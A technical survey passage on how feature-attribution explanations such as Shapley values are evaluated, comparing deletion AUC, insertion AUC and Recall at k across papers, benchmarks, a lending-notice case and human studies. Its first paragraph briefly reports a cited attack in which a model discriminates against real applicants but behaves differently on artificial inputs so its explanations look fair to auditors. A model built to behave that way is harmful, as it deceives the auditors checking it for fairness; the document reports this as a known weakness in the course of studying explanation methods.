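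Faithfulness concerns the model, so a reference for measuring it should normally use a fixed baseline or the marginal version, although both can test the model on impossible inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a table whose third column is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third column creates rows that could never occur, and the model's response to them affects the Shapley values. The paper cites an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves differently on the artificial rows, so its explanations look fair. The Shapley values accurately describe the model's average behaviour on the chosen inputs, but they mislead an auditor who wants to know how it treats real applicants.

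Kumar and colleagues conclude that both versions have serious problems. The conditional version also depends on which columns count as features. Suppose features A and B are independent and add 2 and 3 to the score, so B ranks first. If the table also contains an exact copy of B, B and its copy get 1.5 each, and A ranks first. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a flaw if each suits a different use. This addresses the complaint that there is no single right version, but someone who needs the conditional version still has to decide how to handle copies.

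Correlated features cause another difficulty when a model is retrained, because the old and new models can predict equally well while relying on different members of a correlated pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. A ranking that must put one of the two features first will either change with the model or be wrong for one of them. Exact Shapley values for one trained model therefore cannot serve as ground truth for a retrained version of it.

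### Whether they explain what people want explained

Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values don't match what people want from an explanation. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. Shapley values with a data-based value function explain why the output differs from the average output, but there may be no real case with that average output. A fixed baseline partly answers this objection, since the comparison can be with a particular applicant who got the loan. The Shapley values still average over many mixtures of the two applicants' features, most of which don't match any real applicant.

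Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values give credit to causes that weren't necessary. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. If it has both, neither mutation was necessary, so people prefer to cite the temperature, but Shapley values divide the credit among all three causes. The temperature still ranks first, with a Shapley value of 2/3, compared with 1/6 for each mutation. The objection therefore applies to the division of credit, which Recall at k ignores, and not to this ranking.

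Their product model is a harder case. If the output is the product of several independent features, each with an average of zero, all of them get the same Shapley value. With two features equal to 1 and 10, each gets 5. Equal values are reasonable for measuring the effect of replacing a feature with its average, because replacing either one makes the output zero. They don't help someone who wants to raise the output, since adding 1 to the first feature raises it by 10 and adding 1 to the second raises it by 1.

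### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to make the strongest case against exact Shapley values. It starts from sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise.

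One of their models has four features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output is 0. Features 1, 2 and 3 together guarantee this output and no smaller set does, so feature 4 is irrelevant. The value function averages the output over all values of the removed features, weighted equally. The Shapley values are −0.12 for each of the first three features and 0.17 for feature 4, so the irrelevant feature has the Shapley value with the largest magnitude.

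However, the model still uses feature 4, even though the feature is "irrelevant" in this sense. The model can only output 1 if feature 4 is 1, so learning that feature 4 is 1 doubles the probability of that output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The positive Shapley value reflects this push towards 1, against the actual prediction of 0. If we instead rank the features by how much they support the prediction of 0, features 1, 2 and 3 get 0.12 each and feature 4 gets −0.17, so the top three are exactly the relevant features.

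The signed ranking also puts relevant features above irrelevant ones in the paper's other worked examples, but this isn't true of every model. Combining two of their constructions gives a counterexample with five features. The model outputs 1 if two conditions hold:

- Feature 1 is 1 (if feature 3 is 0), or feature 2 is 1 (if feature 3 is 1).
- Feature 4 or feature 5 is 1.

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Features 2 and 3 together guarantee this output, so feature 3 is relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. Feature 4 is irrelevant but supports the prediction by 0.04, so it ranks above feature 3.

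Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such problems exist for models with arbitrarily many features, but they don't show how common the problems are in trained models. Their formula implies that at least 249 of the 65,536 possible models with four yes-or-no features, or 0.4%, have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero Shapley value. They describe their lower bounds as loose, so the true share may be much higher.

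*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the first of these papers, called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) blamed only the value function and proposed new ones. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a value function that replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction is the same as for the original input and 0 if it isn't. A coalition's value is then the share of possible inputs that keep the prediction. In the four-feature example, this change only reverses the signs of the Shapley values, so feature 4 still has the largest magnitude.

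A stricter value function solves the problem by giving a coalition the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a coalition never creates a guarantee, so the feature's Shapley value is zero by the dummy axiom. In the four-feature example, features 1, 2 and 3 each get 1/3 and feature 4 gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) implements corrected scores of this kind.

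The strict version ignores any effect short of a guarantee, which limits its use as a reference for Recall at k. A feature that makes a prediction 99% certain may get no more credit than one that barely affects it, and if only the complete input guarantees the prediction, all features tie. The strict version is therefore a poor reference for which features raised the model's score, though it is a good one for which features are needed to guarantee a decision.

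### What they reveal about small changes

Shapley values can also mislead people about what would happen if a feature changed slightly. If a model with one feature outputs 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, efficiency requires an attribution of 1. This is true whether the output rises steadily between the two points or climbs to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the output in the first case and may lower it in the second.

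In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this to every attribution method that satisfies efficiency, which they call completeness, and a form of linearity. These methods include Shapley values and integrated gradients. For these methods, no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than a random guess at telling whether the output rises or falls near the input, or whether it responds to a feature at all.

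The theorem requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, as neural networks can, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. The theorem is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They give a medical example of the mistake, in which researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

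Li and colleagues note that this result relies on linearity, as does their own theorem on insertion AUC. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about small changes to an input by making the changes and running the model again. For example, a lender can find out whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant by raising the income in the input. High recall against Shapley values cannot replace this test, because even the exact values would not reliably answer the question.

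### Planted ground truth

Another way to get a reference is to build a task whose important features are known in advance. This avoids choosing a value function, but a test of faithfulness needs features that the model itself is known to use. The 40 genes in Chen and colleagues' simulation don't meet this requirement, because the trained model may have ignored some of them.

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does this by hiding a message in a long text. The prompt gives a language model general instructions, a long passage of unrelated text containing the secret message, and a question about the message. One message gives the password to "the zone of Hagazin" as "Yin". These words are unusual, so the model is unlikely to know the answer from its training. After checking that the model answers correctly, Zhang and colleagues compute an attribution for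 the answer and measure the hit ratio, the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the message and the question.

They tested six existing methods and their own, ABO, which learns how much extra attention to each token makes the answer more likely. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, averaged over different positions of the message.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens |
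|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, the six existing methods assigned between 94% and 99% of their scores to the unrelated text. Results for a 14-billion-parameter model were similar. Even ABO assigned about 85% to that text. Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at AT2 and found that much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

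The methods may still have ranked the tokens well despite these figures. Only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens count as relevant, so AT2's hit ratio of 5.6% means that the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average distractor. If every token had its group's average score, recall at 72 would be perfect at that same hit ratio. The hit ratio adds up thousands of small errors that need not affect the ranking, and the published figures don't show how many relevant tokens were near the top. The target is also crude, since it counts every word of the instructions as relevant and doesn't rank those words against each other.

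TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, so its low hit ratio may be due to estimation error and doesn't show what exact values would look like. The exact Shapley value of a distractor is zero if the distractor never changes the model's score. But Shapley values also count coalitions without the secret message, where the model has to predict the password without seeing it and a distractor may affect the prediction. A distractor can therefore have a non-zero Shapley value even if removing it from the full prompt doesn't change the score.

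## Whether the three metrics agree with one another

In the three-feature example, insertion AUC is best for the order 1, 3, 2, while deletion AUC and Recall at 2 are best for 1, 2, 3. So the metrics can disagree, but one small model doesn't show how often they do in practice. Studies that have measured this reach different answers, partly because they define agreement differently.

### Three meanings of agreement

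One way to test whether two metrics agree is to average each attribution method's scores over many inputs and check whether the same method has the best average under both. This is enough for someone who only needs to choose a method, but it ignores the rest of the ranking.

A stricter requirement is that both metrics rank all the methods in the same order. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

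ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The strictest test of agreement is whether the metrics favor the same method on an individual input, which matters to someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan. Suppose method A scores better than method B on 60 of 100 images under each of two metrics. The metrics give the same overall ranking, but they might agree on which method is better for as few as 20 of the images.

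A related statistic, Krippendorff's α, measures how consistently one metric ranks the methods from one input to the next:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if the ranking is the same for every input and 0 if the rankings vary as much as random ones would.

### Early reliability tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed α from psychological testing, where it measures whether raters agree. They treated each image as a rater of attribution methods. Their experiment used one small classifier, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and, as a control, an edge detector, which finds outlines without using the classifier.

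They tested AOPC by removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most relevant or the least relevant. They also tested a metric that correlates each pixel's attribution score with the drop from removing that pixel alone.

The highest α for any metric was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Even 0.48 was inflated, because most-relevant-first AOPC consistently ranked the edge detector low. Without the edge detector, α fell to 0.37 when the baseline was the mean colour and to 0.13 when it was random colours. An average ranking from this metric would therefore be a poor guide to which attribution is best for a new image. This doesn't prove that the metric is wrong, since the best method may really vary from image to image.

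The two directions of AOPC also ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. With the mean colour as the baseline, gradient × input ranked best when the most relevant pixels were replaced first, but worst when the least relevant pixels were replaced first. The edge detector was among the best in the second test. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and that replacing these with the mean colour removes little information. The test may therefore have correctly shown that the classifier didn't rely on those pixels, even though the edge detector doesn't use any information about the classifier.

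A complete least-relevant-first run is an insertion test done backwards. This one stopped after about 10% of the pixels, so it covers only the last tenth of the insertion curve. The reversal shows that an attribution can be good at identifying the most important pixels but bad at identifying the least important ones. It is weaker evidence about the full insertion AUC.

Correlations across images can also mislead. For SHAP, the AOPC scores in the two directions had a correlation of 0.77, but a large drop is good in one direction and bad in the other. SHAP therefore tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other. A likely reason is that some predictions are fragile and collapse whichever pixels one removes.

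Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general finding. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports a starker conflict between complete tests, using a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. One version of the paper's own method, which learns a mask for each image, had the best insertion AUC from a blurred baseline, at 0.85. Its deletion AUC, where lower is better, was the worst of all at 0.21, compared with 0.13 for a random mask. SmoothGrad had the best deletion AUC, 0.08, but an insertion AUC of only 0.51. The paper calls deletion uninformative in most cases because most methods did no better than random, although two of the four attributions in its table scored better than random.

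### Larger comparisons

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, extended the work of Tomsett and colleagues to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets. For each method, they correlated the scores of every pair of metrics across 256 images per dataset, then averaged the correlations over methods. Most of the correlations were low, so they too found that different metrics seem to measure different things.

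Changing the baseline within one metric usually made less difference than changing the metric. On ImageNet, scores with a mean-colour baseline and scores with a random baseline had a correlation of 0.85 for deletion and 0.54 for insertion. By this measure, deletion was more stable than insertion, the opposite of what Picard and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Picard and colleagues compared rankings of methods, while these correlations compare images. A new baseline can change which images get high insertion scores without changing which method scores best. For deletion, it can change the best method even if mostly the same images get high scores.

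Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepLIFT, image by image, with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines. The metrics largely agreed on the better method within each dataset, but that method differed between datasets. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on roughly 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. On MNIST, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on a majority of images by almost every metric.

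The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024). It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness, on images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space).

Klein and colleagues tested whether different metrics gave each method similar ranks. For each method and set-up, they used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether the ranks varied significantly less across metrics than random ranks from 1 to 17, which have a standard deviation of 4.9. On images, the ranks varied significantly less than random in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over many baselines) and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four other methods, including occlusion and DeepLIFT.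 These figures also include comparisons among robustness metrics and among simplicity metrics.

Metrics can agree in this sense even when they rank a method poorly. Nine of the 11 faithfulness metrics placed Kernel SHAP between 13th and 17th on images. The test doesn't compare deletion with insertion directly, but readers can do so using the published ranks.

| Type of data | Methods | Spearman correlation, deletion and insertion |
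|---|---|---|
| Images | 17 | about 0.65 |
| Medical scans | 17 | 0.13 |
| Point clouds | 14 | 0.68 |

On the medical scans, expected gradients ranked first for deletion and ninth for insertion, while raw attention ranked first for insertion and ninth for deletion. Someone who reported only one of these metrics would have recommended a different method depending on which one they chose.

Versions of the same test can also disagree. Pixel flipping, like deletion, removes features in order of importance, and the two tests' rankings on the medical scans had a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between deletion and region perturbation, an older test that removes whole regions, was only 0.39. The 0.95 correlation is mostly a sign that pixel flipping and deletion are nearly the same test, so it is not independent support for either.

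This also affects Klein and colleagues' proposed remedy, which is to rank the methods by many metrics and report each method's mean rank with its standard deviation. The standard deviation reveals conflicts between metrics, but the mean weights every metric equally, so a benchmark with several versions of deletion counts deletion several times.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared 13 methods and 17 metrics on models that read documents, using eight datasets and four models. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest, and the paper calls them unreliable. But infidelity may differ because it measures how well the sizes of the attribution scores predict changes in the model's output, while deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. It could therefore correlate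 weakly with them even if all three metrics work properly.

Agreement between metrics also depends on how a study pools its results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a metric that builds a new predictor from an explanation and tests it on unseen data. When explanation methods were compared only within the same dataset, model and data split, the new metric's rankings had a correlation of 0.452 with those of the faithfulness correlation metric and 0.433 with those of infidelity. The paper notes that these results differ from the pooled ones, and that the choice between methods is made within a single setting.

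Small conflicts between metrics are common, even when the methods being compared are similar. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested attributions for a language model that classifies medical cases as emergencies or non-emergencies. LIME, which fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, beat Kernel SHAP on deletion AUC (0.194 against 0.211) but lost on sufficiency (−0.096 against −0.108). Lower is better on both. With only 100 examples, either difference could be noise. The paper's variant of SHAP beat both methods on both metrics.

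### Eight kinds of Shapley values

None of these comparisons includes Recall at k, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report all three metrics for the eight formulations of Shapley values in their audit. They averaged the results over logistic regression and tree-based models on tabular risk data, such as credit applications and financial transactions.

| Formulation | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 |
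|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | **0.11** | 0.88 | **0.90** | **0.90** | **0.91** |
| Average-value baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
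| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | **0.95** | **0.90** | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The zero baseline has the best deletion AUC, while the filtered conditional version has the best insertion AUC but ranks sixth on deletion. Across the eight rows, with better results ranked higher, Spearman's correlation is −0.17 between deletion and insertion, 0.45 between deletion and Recall at 1, and 0.55 between insertion and Recall at 1. None of these is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.74 with eight rows. Many of the differences between rows are also small compared with the spread of the scores. For example, the uniform version's deletion AUC is 0.15 ± 0.24.

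Deletion in this table is not the standard metric, because it tracks the model's entropy instead of the score of the predicted class. With H for entropy, x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after removing the top k features, and d for the number of features, the formula is

1 − (1/d) × Σ [H(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)] / [H(x⁽ᵈ⁾) − H(x⁽⁰⁾)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to d. The result is low if the model becomes uncertain quickly. A feature can therefore get no credit even if removing it turns a confident prediction of fraud into an equally confident prediction of no fraud. The insertion scores use entropy in a similar way.

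The recall columns also measure only how well a network approximates each formulation's attributions. For each formulation, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to produce attributions in a single step, then compared them with a more careful Kernel SHAP estimate for that same formulation, so each row has its own reference. A Recall at 1 of 0.53 for counterfactual Shapley values means that the network often missed their top feature, not that those values are less faithful. The audit's main purpose was to compare such metrics with the judgements of fraud analysts.

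### Equal deletion scores, different top tens

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which deletion failed to separate rankings that differed in their overlap with Shapley values. The paper attributes the behaviour of a simulated society to its members, so the features are agents and the model score is a property of the whole group. One of the simulations, SocialLLM, has 20 agents who post and react to messages, and its score measures risky expression. Removing an agent means making it neutral and silent for one step.

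The paper's method uses Aumann–Shapley values, which are integrated gradients with agents as features. The paper compared them with leave-one-out and Shapley values estimated by sampling. Its "deletion AUC" is the average drop in the score, so higher is better.

| Ranking | Deletion | Drop after removing five agents | Kendall correlation with sampled Shapley values | Top-10 Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
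| Sampled Shapley values | 0.153 | 32.3% | reference | reference |
| Aumann–Shapley | 0.153 | 32.3% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.153 | 32.3% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.100 | 21.2% | not reported | not reported |

A Jaccard index of 0.91 means that leave-one-out's top ten agents differ only slightly from the reference top ten. If leave-one-out never missed more than one of those agents, it missed one in about half of the runs, and its average Recall at 10 was about 0.95. Under the same assumption, the average for Aumann–Shapley would be about 0.99. Some of the misses may be errors in the reference, since it is itself a sample.

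The paper attributes the tie to saturation, meaning that the score hardly depends on which few agents are removed. Saturation can't fully explain it, because removing random agents had only about two thirds of the effect. A simpler possibility is that the three rankings were almost the same. With 20 agents there are 190 pairs, so Kendall correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 mean that only four or five pairs were in the opposite order. If the top five agents were the same, the drop after removing five would be identical, and a swap between tenth and eleventh place would affect recall but hardly change deletion.

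EconAgent, another simulation in the paper, has the opposite problem. Aumann–Shapley and leave-one-out both had perfect top-10 overlap with sampled Shapley values, but their deletion scores were 0.516 and 0.517, compared with 0.524 for sampled Shapley values. Any ranking would have perfect top-10 overlap here, because EconAgent has only ten agents.

### Different claims about the model

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between metrics is legitimate. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, the metrics rank the two explanations in strictly opposite orders. One such reversal is enough, so the three-feature example proves that deletion AUC and insertion AUC are rank-non-equivalent. Rank-non-equivalence doesn't measure how often reversals occur.

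To locate the source of a reversal, they divide a metric into three parts, which together form its "faithfulness specification":

- **Comparisons.** These are the altered inputs on which one runs the model. Insertion AUC uses inputs that contain only the top features, and AOPC uses inputs without them.
- **Assessment.** This is the result that counts in the explanation's favour for each comparison. It is a high score for insertion AUC and a large drop for AOPC.
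- **Aggregation.** This is the rule that combines the assessments. Insertion AUC and AOPC take an average, while faithfulness correlation takes a correlation.

They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. All eight check a claim about the model against the model's own scores, but the claims differ. An attribution could mean that certain features are enough to produce the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them. Someone has to specify what is meant, because it can't be determined from the list of scores alone. On this view, faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until the use of the explanation is specified.

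The paper's main case is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant. The paper examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, which takes the difference in log-odds between the applicant and an approved reference applicant and uses Shapley values to divide it among the features. Related features form one factor, and the notice names the k factors with the largest values.

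Shanklin and colleagues show that this is the same as ranking notices by a correlation. One replaces different groups of factors with the reference values, then correlates the drop in the score with the share of the named factors in each group. In the three-feature example, all six possible groups (leaving out the empty group and the full one) have equal weight, and a notice with two reasons gets these results:

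| Features named | Mean Shapley value | Correlation | Recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.75 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.625 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.125 | 0 | 0.5 |

The correlation and Recall at 2 have the same winner, but only the correlation separates the other two notices.

The lending rules help to settle the choice of reference applicant. A notice explains why the lender refused a loan instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant qualify next time. A reference close to the approval threshold suits both purposes. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure.

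The rules don't specify how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

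The three metrics disagree in this case. The table compares the Shapley order with an order that starts with credit history.

| Order | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries, history, credit use | 0.40 | **0.49** | **1** |
| History, late payments, inquiries, credit use | **0.34** | 0.35 | 0.5 |

The second order scores better on deletion because removing the short history immediately removes the whole joint effect. The first scores better on insertion because adding the short history has no effect until high credit use is also added. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by their individual effects. If two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so a ranking by individual effects would leave both off the notice.

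Every number in this example is exact, so measurement error can't explain the conflict. It would be a mistake here to call one metric unreliable because it disagrees with another, and the same may be true of infidelity in the document study. We should expect low correlations between metrics if they test different claims.

But this argument doesn't show that a metric measures its own claim well on a real network. Shanklin and colleagues treat that as a separate question, and accept that some choices, such as the baseline, may be part of either the claim or the measurement. For a lender, the reference applicant is part of the claim, because "worse than a typical approved applicant" and "worse than an excellent one" are different reasons. For someone who only wants to erase part of a photograph, filling it with the mean colour and filling it with random colours are two attempts to do the same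 thing. If the two fills rank attribution methods differently, as they did for Tomsett and colleagues, at least one of the rankings is misleading.

Disagreement between two metrics is therefore poor evidence that either is unreliable. Better evidence is a metric's results changing when the claim being tested stays the same, for example with a different random sample or an equally sensible way of erasing pixels. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, which is safer than relying on one. The lender still has to decide what to claim in the notice. If the lender claims to name the factors with the largest shares of the difference in log-odds, the relevant test is Recall at k against Shapley values. If the lender claims that correcting a named factor would help this applicant, the relevant test is to correct that factor alone and run the model again.

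## Whether the scores match human judgement

Attributions are mostly for people to read, so it matters whether the ones that score well on deletion AUC, insertion AUC or Recall at k also do well by human standards. Researchers have judged attributions by how much they overlap with the regions or words people marked as important, how clear people find them, and whether they improve people's decisions.

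A faithfulness score should predict overlap with human annotations only if the model relies on the same evidence as people. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), for example, gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A classifier trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, which was only possible by using the articles. A faithful attribution must therefore highlight "a" and "the", which no annotator would mark as signs of a good or bad review.

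Faithful attributions can look odd even when the model is right. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) discusses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" a positive score. The score is faithful because hiding the word turns the model's prediction from positive to negative, but few people would mark "never" as a positive word.

A faithfulness score is less likely to predict clarity, because how clear an explanation seems depends on its length, its wording and whether it fits what the reader expected. The three metrics don't measure any of these.

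How closely faithfulness scores relate to people's decisions depends on what they have to decide. Knowing which features the model uses should help people predict what it will do. If they have to find the right answer, their success also depends on the model's accuracy and their own knowledge. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction helps them only if they can tell that the model used bad evidence.

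### Overlap with human annotations

People don't fully agree on what to mark, which limits how much any attribution can overlap with their choices. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement between annotators as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.84 for the sentiment of film reviews, 0.64 for grammatical errors and 0.46 for hate speech. The first two figures may be too high, because those annotators were checking words that a language model had already picked out.

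*ICE* compared how faithful language-model attributions are with how much they overlap with human annotations, using the top 20% of tokens. It concluded that overlap doesn't appear to measure faithfulness. With about 400 examples per model, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it could have missed a weaker one.

Low overlap is also hard to interpret. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) examined three models that assign diagnosis codes to hospital records. The passages with the highest attention weights almost never matched the passages people had marked. The models may have used different evidence from people, or the attention weights may have been a poor guide to what the models used, and overlap can't show which. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) accordingly lists the use of human annotations as ground truth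 among the field's reasoning errors.

Some recent methods do well on both faithfulness and human standards. Kang and colleagues explained a language model's answers to questions about several Wikipedia articles, and the groups of sentences that their method found important aligned with those that annotators had marked as necessary. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, report that their method beat existing ones on both faithfulness and agreement with annotations. The image method in *ConEx* (2026) had the best insertion and deletion scores on bird photographs and ranked first in an evaluation of how understandable the explanations were.

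These results show that a method can do well on both scores, but not that one score predicts the other, since the remaining methods could rank very differently on the two. Overlap is also most likely when the model solves the task as a person would, for example by reading the sentences that contain the answer.

### Early studies of usefulness

In one of the first tests of what people learn from heat maps, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used the maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

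Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. Everyone saw the image, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The classifier got two thirds of the test images wrong, including images altered to fool it. The table shows how often people judged correctly.

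| Additional explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Neither attribution method clearly beat the heat map that ignored the classifier. Extremal perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the predicted class's score high, which is close to what insertion AUC measures. Yet it made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. The similar training images helped most on ImageNet. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, likewise found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed heat maps.

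The ImageNet results were better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in practice. People with heat maps then beat an automatic rule based on the classifier's confidence by 6 to 8 percentage points. But people who saw only the confidence score already beat the rule by 4 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three automatic scores predicted how well people did with each heat map. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in the other cases. All three scores measured overlap with boxes that people drew around the objects. The study is therefore evidence that overlap is a poor predictor of better decisions, but it is not direct evidence about deletion or insertion AUC.

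Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, came closer to giving people an insertion test. They used three attribution methods to rank the pixels in photographs of happy and angry faces. Each of 62 people saw the top 5% of the pixels, then more in steps up to 60%, and said which expression they recognised. The researchers gave the model similarly masked images.

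People did best with guided backpropagation, a method that passes back only positive gradients and tends to highlight edges. LRP came second and the plain gradient last. The model's accuracy gave no clear ranking, and the plain gradient sometimes came first. Only ten photographs were used, so chance may explain some of the difference. The two tests also measure different things, because people can recognise a smile from a few edges even if the model doesn't use them. Their success shows that the pixels were informative to people, but not that the attribution was faithful.

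### Predicting what a model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested with 1,150 participants whether attributions help people predict a model's output. Participants studied images along with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's output for new images shown without heat maps. "Utility" is the accuracy of people who trained with heat maps divided by that of people who trained without them, so a value above 1 means the heat maps helped.

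| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

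Bold marks the methods that were significantly better than no heat map. In the husky task, the model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. A heat map that highlighted snow would fail a test of overlap with the animal, but it could show people what they needed to know to predict the model's output. By the last session, people trained with Grad-CAM predicted the output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people trained without heat maps.

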